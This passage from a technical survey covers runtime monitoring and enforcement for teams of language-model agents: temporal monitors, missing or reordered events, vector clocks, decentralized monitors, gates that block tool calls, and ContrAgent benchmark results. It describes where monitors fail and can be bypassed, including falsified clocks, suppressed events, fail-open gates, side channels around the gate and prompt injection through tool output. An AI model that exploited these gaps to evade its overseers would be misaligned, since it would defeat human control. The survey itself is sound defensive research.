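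A team could also skip the propositions and ask a language model to judge the whole conversation. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in simulations. Small language models that only labelled events for a temporal monitor matched or outperformed much larger models that judged the logs directly. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests they had trouble with the order of events rather than with recognising them.

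This comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because the correct answers came from the same monitor run with perfect labels. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better. But in a separate test on artificial traces with known answers, the judges' accuracy also fell as the distance between the relevant events grew, a problem that a temporal monitor does not have.

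### When events are missing

Even a well-chosen observation function fails if events are lost on the way. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor that treats an incomplete trace as complete may miss a violation or report a false one. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four basic disturbances. Each can mislead a monitor for the repair team:

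| Disturbance | What happens | What the monitor receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | request, approve, exec | request, exec | False alarm for R1 |
| Reordering | request, exec, approve | request, approve, exec | Missed violation of R1 |
| Corruption | request, reject, exec | request, approve, exec | Missed violation of R1 |
| Stutter (repetition) | request, approve, exec, exec | request, approve, approve, exec, exec | Missed violation of R4 |

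Ferguson and colleagues ask which rules are immune to which disturbances. R1 is immune to stutter because repeating an event does not change whether an approval came first, but R4 counts events, so stutter can change its result.

If events can go missing but nobody can forge them, a monitor can still prove some violations. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies rules whose violation can be proved from a finite set of events, whatever else happened. For example, if the monitor receives two execution events for plan A, the team must have executed it twice. Receiving fewer than two proves nothing, because an execution event may be missing. R1 is harder to check because an apparent violation may only mean that the approval event is missing.

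The monitor can conclude that something did not happen only if it can establish that its record is complete. Kekatos and colleagues have each agent number its events. If the Reviewer's event 7 arrives without event 6, then event 6 happened but was lost or is still in transit. Losing the Reviewer's latest event leaves no gap in the numbering, so each agent also regularly reports the highest number it has used. If these reports stop as well, the monitor can only return "unknown".

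Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor needs a third answer, besides "violation" and "no violation", for rules that need evidence from at least two agents. An attacker may suppress the decisive event in one run, while in another the agent never sends it. The monitor observes the same events in both runs, but the correct verdicts differ. A monitor that must choose "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline will therefore be wrong in one of them. As with the sufficiency condition, no algorithm can recover the missing information.

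### Inferring hidden events

Some events never produce a record, but the monitor may be able to infer them from their effects. Suppose the Executor can start a repair by hand, without an exec event, and the monitor also receives a temperature reading at every step. Bollig gives four abstract systems that illustrate what the monitor can infer. In terms of the repair example, they are:

- One step after a hidden repair the reading is still normal, and from the next step on it is always high. Nothing else causes a high reading. The monitor can detect every hidden repair after two steps.
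- The reading always stays normal. The monitor can never detect a hidden repair.
- The reading becomes high at some point after a hidden repair, but the delay has no limit. The monitor eventually detects every hidden repair, but the team cannot rely on any deadline.
- The reading is blank at the moment of a hidden repair and normal otherwise. The monitor detects the repair immediately, provided that no filter has deleted the blank step.

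A system is diagnosable with delay D if, D steps after any hidden event, every possible run that looks the same to the monitor also contains a hidden event. Bollig proves that a reliable detector exists exactly when the system is diagnosable. The detector raises the alarm once every run that fits the observations contains a hidden event. If the system isn't diagnosable, some run with a hidden event still looks the same, D steps after the event, as a run without one, so any detector either misses the event or raises a false alarm.

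The same condition lets the monitor rule out a hidden event, also with a delay of D steps. If a finite automaton describes the system, a program can check diagnosability in polynomial time. But the result depends on that description. If hot weather can also cause high readings and the model omits this, the detector will raise false alarms.

### Probabilities for gaps

If several explanations for a gap remain, a monitor can keep them all. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes an earlier LTL monitor that marks lost events with a special symbol and has an extra state for them. In *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) give each explanation a probability.

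An earlier version from 2022 included the probabilities in the trace expression. The new version leaves the expression unchanged and lists the probabilities separately, for each set of events that can occur next. At a gap, the monitor creates one new state for each possible event and multiplies the state's probability by the event's probability.

In the paper's example, the first message is either message 1, with probability 0.7, or message 4, with probability 0.3. After two gaps, four explanations remain:

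| First message | Second message | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

If the monitor instead receives message 2 after the first gap, only the explanation that begins with message 1 fits the protocol. Its probability is 0.7 under the "observation" semantics, which includes only the uncertainty from gaps, and 0.42 under the "guess" semantics, which also includes how likely message 2 was. The guess semantics gives the same results as the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models, a common type of statistical model, so a team that already has such a model can convert it.

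Ancona and colleagues note that the probability does not rise to 1, because the first message may have been message 4 and the second a violation. The protocol's probabilities don't include how often agents break the protocol, so the team has to estimate that separately. Suppose the monitor receives "request, gap, exec", and the Reviewer approves 70% of requests. The explanation with an approval has a probability of 0.7, but the probability of a violation isn't necessarily 0.3, because it depends on how often the Executor ignores rejections. If the Executor carries out every approved plan and ignores one rejection in a hundred, the probability that this execution followed a rejection is 0.003 / 0.703, or about 0.4%. If it ignores every rejection, the probability is 30%.

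The method also requires one gap for each missing event, so the monitor has to know how many events it missed, which it can work out if the events are numbered. The number of explanations can grow quickly. With two possibilities at each gap, ten gaps can produce 1,024 states.

Gaps can also arise when observers disagree. If three observers record the same run but disagree about its second and fourth events, Ancona and colleagues replace those two events with gaps and keep the rest.

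## When no observer sees every message

A central monitor needs the team's events in one order. If the Operator, the Reviewer and the Executor run on different machines, it may be impossible to determine that order, because messages take time to arrive, the machines share no exact clock, and each agent can record only its own events. This problem remains even if every agent's record is complete.

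### Causal order

Suppose the Reviewer may withdraw an approval by sending a new message type, revoke. In one run, the Reviewer approves plan A, notices a mistake, and sends a revoke message, which is still in transit when the Executor starts work. To describe this run, we have to treat sending and receiving a message as separate events.

In 1978, Lamport proposed ordering events only where one could have influenced the other. An event e is causally before an event f if:

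- the same agent performs both and e comes first,
- e is the sending of a message and f is its receipt, or
- a chain of such steps leads from e to f.

Two events are concurrent if neither is causally before the other. In the example, the approval is causally before the start of the repair, but the revocation and the start of the repair are concurrent.

Let the team's rule be that a repair needs an approval that the Reviewer has not revoked since:

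G(exec → (¬revoke S approve))

Here approve and revoke occur when the Reviewer sends them. Three orderings of the run fit the causal order. The Reviewer may have sent the revocation before the Executor received the approval, after the Executor received it but before the repair started, or after the repair started. The rule holds only in the last case. A central monitor that merges the agents' logs has to choose one ordering, and its verdict depends on that choice.

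Agents can compute the causal order with vector clocks, which Fidge and Mattern introduced in the late 1980s. Each agent keeps one counter for every member of the team, starting at zero. It adds one to its own counter at each of its events and attaches all its counters to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it first raises any counter that is lower than the one in the message, then adds one to its own. In the example, the counters for the Operator, the Reviewer and the Executor develop as follows:

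| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Operator sends request | (1, 0, 0) |
| Reviewer receives request | (1, 1, 0) |
| Reviewer sends approval | (1, 2, 0) |
| Reviewer sends revocation | (1, 3, 0) |
| Executor receives approval | (1, 2, 1) |
| Executor starts repair | (1, 2, 2) |
| Executor receives revocation | (1, 3, 3) |

One event is causally before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The revocation has the higher Reviewer counter and the start of the repair has the higher Executor counter, so the two events are concurrent. The clock also shows that when the Executor started the repair, it had information about only the first two of the Reviewer's events, and the revocation was the third.

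Restricting the rules is one way to avoid choosing an ordering. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, presents a three-valued temporal logic for partially ordered events. The developer lists which actions are independent, and every formula then has the same verdict however independent events are ordered. But if revoke and exec are listed as independent, no formula can forbid an execution after a revocation. Monitor size can also grow with the nesting depth of "until" operators faster than any fixed number of stacked exponentials.

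### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) instead evaluates each rule from the position of the agent that has to act on it. The logic is part of ZipperGen, a framework that derives a program for each agent from one global workflow written by a developer. Each branching decision belongs to a single agent, and a formula called a guard determines which branch that agent takes.

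The past operators Y and S follow the history of a single agent, and two further operators refer to other agents. An event is visible if it is the present event or causally precedes it.

- @A(φ) is true if φ holds at the latest visible event of agent A.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

If no event of A is visible, @A(φ) is false, and so is any comparison that uses @A.x.

Suppose the Reviewer stores the current plan and its status in two variables and updates them before sending each message. The Executor's guard could then be:

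@Reviewer.plan = plan ∧ @Reviewer(status ≠ revoked S status = approved)

In words, the Reviewer's latest visible state concerns the Executor's plan, and as of that state the Reviewer had approved the plan and not revoked the approval. In the example run, the Reviewer's latest visible event is sending the approval, so the guard is true and the Executor may start.

A guard that required only the absence of a revocation, ¬@Reviewer(status = revoked), would be dangerous because it would be true even if the Executor had never received a message from the Reviewer.

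It also matters whether S is inside or outside the @ operator. Suppose the Reviewer revokes the approval, sets the status to "checking" and sends another message, which arrives before the revocation does. The guard above becomes false as soon as that message arrives, because the Reviewer's history contains the revocation. If a developer writes S outside the @ operator, it is evaluated over the Executor's history instead. The Executor observed the status "approved" and then "checking", but never "revoked", so this version wrongly remains true.

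Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write a guard of this kind from a short description. In one of three attempts, the agent mistakenly placed S outside the operator, then found the error with its own tests. All three final guards gave the right answer for all 27 possible sequences of three status updates.

### A merge after a failed test

Bollig's main example is a team that reviews changes to software. A TestRunner tests each change, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge the change into the main program. The TestRunner may keep testing after it reports a pass, so a later test can still fail.

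The Committer's guard requires that both reviewers' latest visible states concern the proposed change. For the tests, it also requires:

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" in the same event in which it takes up a new change, so an earlier change's pass cannot count for the new one. The condition for the Security agent has the same form.

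In one run, the TestRunner reports a pass, and the Committer receives the report. Another test then fails, but the failure report is still in transit when the Committer receives the proposal to merge. The guard is true, and the Committer merges a change that has already failed a test.

A monitor that read a log sorted by sending time would find the failure before the merge and block the merge. That would be the better decision, but the failure report also takes time to arrive, and the monitor could make that decision only if the report reached it in time.

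### Computing a guard

Each agent computes its guards locally. It stores a vector clock and two tables. One table holds the truth value of every subformula at each agent's latest visible event, and the other holds the values of other agents' variables that guards use. At each event, the agent does the following.

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, it compares the message's clock with its own. Wherever the message has the higher counter for some agent, it copies that agent's entries from the message. It then updates its clock.
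2. It saves the truth values from its own previous event.
3. It adds one to its own counter.
4. It updates its variables.
5. It evaluates all subformulas, starting with the smallest. For Y and S it uses the saved values. For @B(φ), where B is another agent, it looks up the stored value of φ at B's latest visible event.
6. It stores the results. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches the clock and both tables.

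A message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer entries, because its counters for other agents are no higher than those in messages the same sender sent after it.

Bollig proves that, after every event, the algorithm computes "true" for each guard exactly when the guard holds at that event under the logic's definition. The main step of the proof concerns the receipt of a message. The sender and the receiver each have information about B's events up to some point. Together they have information up to the later of the two points, so the higher counter and its entries are the right ones to keep.

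The proof assistant Lean has checked the definitions, the update procedure and this theorem. The checked version represents the tables as mathematical functions, so it does not cover the actual program's finite tables or their size limits. The theorem also assumes that every message carries the sender's true clock and tables. An agent that falsified them could mislead the receiver and every agent the receiver passes them on to.

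Bollig measured the cost for the code-review guard, which has 16 subformulas, and for larger artificial guards:

| Guard | Agents | Time per received message | Data added to each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 2 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 128 comparisons, 128 variables | 8 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

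These times exclude encoding and transmission. They are negligible for a team of language-model agents, but the added data could matter in a large team because it grows with the number of agents times the number of subformulas.

### Why the counters cannot be bounded

The counters in a vector clock grow for as long as the run lasts, and a fixed number of bits cannot replace them if any number of messages may be in transit. *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* (Bollig, Fortin and Gastin, 2018) proves that in this case, with three or more agents, no deterministic protocol with finitely many states and message contents lets every agent always identify its most recent information about the others.

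In a simplified version of their argument, a Reviewer sends reports numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Odd-numbered reports go straight to the Executor, and even-numbered ones go through a relay.

1. Suppose the Executor receives k direct reports, the last of which is report 2k − 1, and then the relayed reports 2, 4, 6 and so on.
2. The first relayed report that is newer than all the direct ones is report 2k, the k-th to arrive. The Executor therefore has to remember k.
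3. If the Executor has finitely many states, two different values of k leave it in the same state.
4. The relayed messages are identical in both cases, so the Executor switches to them at the same point in both, which is wrong for one of them.

The reports cannot carry their numbers, because there are only finitely many possible message contents. Bollig and colleagues construct a nondeterministic protocol that guesses which report is the most recent and rejects the run if a guess was wrong, but this does not help an agent that has to decide immediately. In practice, the length of the run limits how large the counters can grow.

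### Protocols that agents cannot follow

A correct guard guarantees that a decision was right given what the agent could know at the time. In the example run, the Executor carries out a revoked plan even though its guard is correct. No monitor on the Executor's side could have prevented this, because nothing the Executor had received distinguished this run from one without a revocation.

The protocol itself causes the difficulty. Suppose it requires that either the Reviewer sends the Executor a revocation or the Executor tells the Reviewer that work has started, but not both. Each agent can send its message before the other's arrives, so neither can ensure that the team obeys the rule.

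*On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, 2019) studies which protocols agents can follow without extra messages. Each agent follows a projection of the protocol, which keeps only the events in which that agent takes part. The protocol is strongly enactable if the runs the agents produce together are exactly the runs it permits, and weakly enactable if they are only some of the permitted runs.

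The result depends on how the network delivers messages and on what "before" means. In the paper's example, Alice has booked Bob's apartment and finds a better one. The booking platform charges her unless she cancels with Bob before she reserves with Carol. Alice sends the two messages in the right order, but Carol receives the reservation before Bob receives the cancellation, and the platform charges her. Ferrando and colleagues wrote a program that checks four meanings of "before" against six models of message delivery:

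| Required order | Delivery that makes the protocol enactable |
|---|---|
| Bob receives the cancellation before Alice sends the reservation | Each message arrives before anyone sends another |
| Bob receives the cancellation before Carol receives the reservation | As above, or messages arrive in the order of sending, at least for each sender |
| Alice sends the cancellation before she sends the reservation | All six models |
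| Alice sends the cancellation before Carol receives the reservation | All six models, but in five of them only weakly |

A choice between "a messages b" and "b messages a", like the one between the revocation and the notice, is enactable only if each message arrives before anyone sends another. A single agent's choice between messaging b and messaging c is enactable under all six models.

The repair team can therefore fix its protocol by leaving the decision to one agent. Just before starting a repair, the Executor asks the Reviewer for a final confirmation, which the Reviewer gives or refuses. After confirming, the Reviewer may no longer revoke, so it can't stop the repair. This change also adds one exchange of messages per repair.

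### Splitting a protocol among monitors

A central monitor can become a bottleneck in a large team, so a developer may prefer to give each agent its own monitor, which checks messages against that agent's projection of the protocol. However, separate monitors can miss violations that a central one would detect.

*Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) gives two examples about students writing a paper. In the first, either Alice asks Dave for a meeting because the results are good, or Carol asks Bob for one because they are not, but not both. If both messages are sent, each agent's monitor sees only one of them and accepts it, so none detects the violation. In the second, Carol must wait until Alice has submitted the paper before telling Dave that it is submitted. No agent's monitor receives both events, so none can check their order.

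In both cases, the protocol relates two events that have no agent in common, either as alternatives or as consecutive steps. Ferrando and colleagues call such a pair a critical point. To check it, one monitor has to cover an agent from each event. The meeting example has four minimal groupings: Alice with Carol, Alice with Bob, Dave with Carol, or Dave with Bob. The remaining agents can each have their own monitor.

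Their algorithm, DecAMon, takes a protocol written as a trace expression, finds its critical points and computes groupings that cover them all, called monitoring-safe partitions. They prove that a central monitor detects a violation of a critical point if and only if the monitor of some group in the partition detects it. A protocol can have many such partitions. For one protocol with 15 agents, DecAMon found 5,632 in about two minutes, but it needed only 9 milliseconds to find a single partition.

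If each message counts as a single event involving both its sender and receiver, the team's protocol for a single repair has no critical points. The Reviewer takes part in the request and in either answer, approval or rejection, and the Executor takes part in both the approval and the execution. Each agent can therefore have its own monitor.

This changes if sending and receiving are separate events, since each then involves only one agent. Ferrando and colleagues give a protocol of this kind that cannot be split at all:

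1. a sends a message to b.
2. b receives it.
3. a sends a message to c.
4. c receives it.

Steps 1 and 2 have no agent in common, so one monitor has to cover both a and b. Steps 3 and 4 likewise require one monitor for a and c, so all three agents need the same monitor. For example, a monitor for b alone cannot check that a sent the message b received. The repair protocol has the same problem when its messages are split this way.

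The team can relax the requirement if it trusts the network to deliver only messages that an agent has sent. Otherwise it needs a single monitor for all the agents, and that monitor has to receive every event in order, which is difficult across separate machines.

### Checking separate logs

After a session, the team can collect the agents' logs and check them together. Without a shared clock, the check usually tests whether the logs can be merged into at least one trace that the protocol permits. A run that violated the protocol can therefore pass. In the run with the revocation, one of the three possible orderings satisfies the rule, so the logs pass even if the Reviewer in fact sent the revocation first.

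Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2020), in *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions (long version)*, prove that this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. They show that a fast method could also solve a known hard puzzle. The puzzle consists of clauses with three conditions each, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that exactly one condition in each clause is true. Take these two clauses:

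- v₁, not v₂, v₄
- v₁, v₃, not v₄

The corresponding protocol has one agent per clause and one choice per variable, and all the choices run in parallel:

| Variable | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Agents 1 and 2 each send a message | Nothing happens |
| v₂ | Nothing happens | Agent 1 sends a message |
| v₃ | Agent 2 sends a message | Nothing happens |
| v₄ | Agent 1 sends a message | Agent 2 sends a message |

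Suppose each agent's log contains exactly one message. The protocol permits these logs if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Here, setting v₁ to false and the other variables to true solves it.

The difficulty comes from the number of agents and choices. A direct search is feasible for a small team, but it has to consider every combination of positions in the logs, together with the state of the protocol. Three logs of 100 events each have 101³ combinations, or about a million, while ten have about 10²⁰.

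Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata*, move part of the work to the individual agents. Their method applies to protocols in which each round of a loop ends before the next begins, because a finite automaton can represent these protocols. If the repair team's protocol loops over repairs, each repair must therefore end before the next begins.

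The method first derives, for each agent, a smaller automaton that accepts exactly the logs the agent could produce in some permitted run. In the worst case, this step takes time exponential in the size of the protocol's automaton, but the team has to do it only once. Checking a log then takes time proportional to its length.

A central check is still necessary because each log can fit some permitted run even when no single permitted run fits them all. For example, the Reviewer's log may record an approval while the Operator's log records receiving a rejection. To speed up the central check, each local checker also reports which parts of the protocol's automaton its log could have used, and the central program searches only the parts common to all the logs.

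Weil-Kennedy and colleagues compared this method with a purely central search on four automata, with logs of 200 to 250 events in total. Preparing the local checkers took less than 2 milliseconds. When one agent's log was wrong by itself, the method was between 2 and almost 1,000 times as fast as the central search on three of the four automata. When the logs conformed to the protocol, it took about 20 to 90 times as long. A team whose sessions mostly conform would save time with the central search, but the local checks identify the agent whose log is wrong without anyone having to collect the other logs.

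## From detecting violations to preventing them

Checking the logs after a session can identify the agent that broke the protocol, but by then the machine may already be damaged. To prevent a violation, a monitor has to act before the event happens. It might end the run, hold the event back, or replace it with another. The rules it can enforce depend on which of these actions it can take, and on which events.

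### Ending the run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a system's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems belong to this class. Let P be the set of runs, finite or infinite, that such a monitor allows. Schneider's argument that P must be a safety property has three premises:

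1. The monitor judges each run by itself. It has no information about other runs, so it cannot enforce confidentiality or the equal treatment of Operators, which compare several runs.
2. The monitor cannot rely on the future. If a prefix u is not in P, the monitor has to end the run there, even if a later event would have put things right, because the run might stop before that event. So if u is not in P, no continuation of u is in P.
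3. The monitor has to act after finitely many steps. So if a run is not in P, some finite prefix of it is not in P.

Any run outside P has a finite prefix u that is also outside P, by the third premise. Every continuation of u is outside P too, by the second premise. Every run outside P therefore has a bad prefix, so P is a safety property by definition.

Schneider points out that some safety properties have no monitor of this kind. A monitor can also prevent violations by stopping every run. Basin, Jugé and colleagues rule this out in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by requiring a monitor to stop every run that breaks the rule (soundness) and no run that follows it (transparency).

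To enforce R1, the monitor ends the run when the Executor tries to start a repair without an approval. It can also enforce R3, which requires an answer within five events of a request, but the result is less useful. If four events have followed a request without an answer and the fifth would not be an answer either, the monitor ends the run before the fifth event happens. This prevents a violation of R3, but the Operator still has no answer and the agents have stopped working.

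### Holding events back

In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker gave monitors the further powers to suppress an event while the run continues and to insert events. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed monitors that can do both and can also end the run. These monitors, called edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose the Executor may shut down a pump only if it starts the backup pump afterwards, G(shutdown → F backup). A run that ends right after the shutdown order breaks this rule, but a run that continues with a backup order satisfies it. A monitor that can only end runs must either end the run at the shutdown order, which interferes with Executors that would have started the backup, or allow the order and risk that the backup order never comes.

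An edit automaton suppresses the shutdown order and stores it. When the Executor orders the backup, the automaton sends both orders to the pumps in their original sequence. If the backup order never comes, the pumps receive nothing, which also satisfies the rule.

Holding back the shutdown call works only if the delay does no harm and the Executor can give the second order without the result of the first. A language-model agent usually waits for a tool's result before it chooses its next call. If the monitor returns nothing during the delay, the agent may wait forever. If the monitor reports a shutdown that hasn't happened, the agent continues with false information.

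### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider's monitors can stop any step. Basin and colleagues instead distinguish controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events that it can only observe. A clock tick is only observable, because no monitor can stop time. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units.

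The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule. It observes the failure, counts the ticks and refuses logins until enough time has passed. Under the delivery rule, after the prefix "request, tick, tick, tick", the delivery may still arrive in time, so a transparent monitor must not end the run. If the next event is another tick, the rule is broken, and the monitor could not have prevented it.

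Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety. Every forbidden run must have a bad prefix whose last event the monitor can prevent, not just observe. A program must also be able to decide whether the next event breaks the rule. Determining whether a rule is enforceable is PSPACE-complete for rules given as finite automata. No program can do this for all context-free rules, although it is easy for R4, which is context-free.

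For the repair team, this gives:

| Rule | What the monitor has to stop | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R4, R5 | The start of a repair | Yes |
| R3, within five events | Any fifth event that is not an answer | Yes, by bringing the team to a halt |
| R3, within 60 seconds | The passage of time | No |
| R2 | Nothing, since no finite prefix breaks it | No |

Schneider noted that a maximum waiting time turns availability into a safety property. As the table shows, this helps little with enforcement, because a deadline lets a monitor detect a missing answer but not prevent one.

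A monitor may also have only partial control over an agent's actions. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) arranges actions in a lattice according to how much control the monitor has over them. For example, a monitor at the repair team's machine might be able to suppress an execution but not start one.

### A Reviewer that never answers

R2 requires an answer to every request. If the Reviewer stays silent, ending the run or suppressing other agents' messages leaves the request unanswered. Only insertion can add the missing event. The monitor could send a rejection itself after 60 seconds, and the trace would then satisfy R2 as written, because the formula does not specify who answers.

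But the Reviewer still hasn't judged the plan. If R2 required an answer from the Reviewer in particular, the monitor would have to forge one. A forged approval would be dangerous because the Executor could then carry out a plan that nobody had checked. An automatic rejection is safer, and a team can sensibly adopt it if the message states that the time ran out. This changes the protocol so that it no longer depends on the Reviewer.

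A monitor can also prompt an agent to take a required action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor for the tool calls of language-model agents. If a rule requires a certain call as the agent's next action, ContrAgent prompts the agent to make that call and rejects any other. If the rule only requires the call eventually, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session. The agent can ignore either prompt and finish without making the call, and ContrAgent then records a violation.

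### Four conditions for prevention

Even a rule that is enforceable in principle needs a system in which blocking works. Ferrando proves a prevention result for the framework described earlier, AgenticRV. Let L be the set of permitted sequences of effects, where an effect is an action that has actually changed something. L contains the empty sequence and all prefixes of its members. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far and x the effect that an agent now requests. The result has four assumptions, and the repair team could fail each of them:

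1. Every effect passes through a gate that can hold it back. An Executor that can also reach the machine through a command line fails this assumption.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the gate checks x against the true u. Suppose two Executors request a repair at the same moment and there is one unused approval. If the gate checks both requests before either repair starts, it allows both, and the team breaks R4.
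3. The gate rejects every x for which ux is not in L, and the system waits for its decision. A gate that receives a wrong label for x, or that answers only after the repair has started, fails this assumption.
4. A rejection or a failure of the gate blocks the effect. Some teams configure their systems to continue when a monitor does not respond, and this assumption then fails whenever the monitor crashes.

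Under these assumptions, the completed effects always form a sequence in L. The proof is by induction. At the start, u is empty and belongs to L. If the gate blocks x, u stays the same. If the gate releases x, ux belongs to L, because otherwise the gate would have blocked x.

The first assumption limits what a monitor can prevent on today's protocols. AgenticRV can hold back an MCP tool call before it reaches the server. In one test, it let a harmless call through and blocked a call to delete records. For A2A, it can hold back an outgoing message or a request for a new task, but it can only observe the status updates and results that come back. An Operator's monitor can therefore block a repair task before it reaches a remote agent. After releasing the task, the monitor can send a cancellation request but cannot control what the agent does.

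### Attempts and effects

When a gate blocks a repair, the attempt has happened but the effect hasn't. Ferrando points out that a monitor that doesn't distinguish the two may block valid requests. Suppose the Executor tries to start a repair too early, the gate blocks it, and the Reviewer then approves the plan. The table compares the three-state monitor for R1, which reads attempts, with a gate that checks only whether an approval has occurred before the current request.

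| Event | R1 monitor that reads attempts | Gate for the current request |
|---|---|---|
| request | undecided | – |
| Executor attempts the repair | violated, blocks | blocks |
| approve | violated | – |
| Executor attempts the repair again | violated, blocks | allows |

The R1 monitor's verdict is correct, because the attempt came before any approval and no later event can change that. But if the team blocks whenever the verdict is "violated", the monitor will block every later repair, even a valid one. This might be appropriate if the team suspects the Executor of malice, but it is a poor response to a single premature call.

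Resetting the monitor after each refusal does not always work, because it also deletes the approvals and revocations that later decisions depend on. Ferrando suggests having the gate decide on the current request from the relevant history while a separate monitor keeps a permanent record of violations. ContrAgent similarly removes a rejected call from the trace it checks.

The difference also matters for the rule that each approval covers one execution. Suppose the Reviewer approves a plan, but another monitor blocks the Executor's first call because it contains a forbidden file path. If the blocked attempt uses up the approval, the gate will refuse the corrected call too, although the Executor has repaired nothing. The gate should check each attempt but mark the approval as used only when the repair goes ahead.

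### Two monitors with different information

Ferrando tested blocking on an incident-response workflow in LangGraph. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before a fix, and blocked reports labelled secret. A report monitor read the destination and text of each report and had no record of earlier events. Seven scripted sequences contained 34 tool requests, 28 safe and six unsafe. No combination of monitors blocked a safe request, but they differed in how many of the six unsafe ones they let through:

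| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests that got through |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 6 |
| Temporal monitor alone | 2 |
| Report monitor alone | 2 |
| Temporal and report monitor together | 0 |

The temporal monitor let through a report to a forbidden destination and the mislabelled secret report described earlier. The report monitor let through two fixes, one with no approval and one whose approval was too old. Each monitor missed exactly the violations outside its view. Together they enforced both sets of rules, in line with Schneider's observation that monitors used in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies.

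No language model chose the actions in this experiment, and requests arrived one at a time. The results confirm that the gates work as designed on the selected cases, but they can't show how often a real agent would make an unsafe request. Ferrando also ran the temporal monitor with a small language model, but only once in each of four scenarios, which is too few runs to estimate a rate.

### ContrAgent on operating procedures

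Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with language models that chose their own actions. Each ContrAgent rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour, both written in temporal logic on finite traces. The propositions are simple tests, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit.

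Before each tool call, ContrAgent works out which propositions would be true if the call went ahead and rewrites each formula by progression. If what remains of any formula is "false", ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a message explaining why, for example that the agent must check the policy before issuing a refund. The agent can then try again. Because ContrAgent relies on simple progression, it may report some violations late.

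The live test ran gemini-2.5-flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. It covered seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels, with 40 tasks in each. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Condition | Success | Safety | Median time added per task |
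|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – (1.96 s in total) |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates ContrAgent's benefit, because the unguarded agent had never received the procedure. An agent with the procedure in its prompt reached 94%. ContrAgent's main advantage over prompting is that the agent refused fewer permitted tasks, and this advantage grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them.

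Safety also depended less on the quality of the model under enforcement. With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety fell to 45% for the prompted agent but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. Success under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since blocking a wrong action doesn't help the model find the right one.

Checking a call on SOPBench against 38 to 65 contracts took a median of 0.097 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The checks can therefore account for only a small part of the 0.135 seconds added per task. The rest probably comes from extra steps the agent takes after a refusal.

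A second experiment suggests the contracts may be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, and the contracts detected only 75% of them. Correcting the most influential proposition raised this by 0.3 percentage points, so most of the missed runs broke rules that the contracts did not cover. For gemini-2.5-flash, the contracts detected 55% of 95 unsafe runs, the lowest share for any model. This is hard to reconcile with the same model's 98% safety in the live test. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

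Xiao and colleagues also replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool output. Across 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, so the gate had nothing to block. The contracts used the benchmark's information about which targets were legitimate for each task, which a real team would have to supply itself. A replay also ends at the first blocked call, so it can't show what the agent would have tried next.

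### Checking a call while the model writes it

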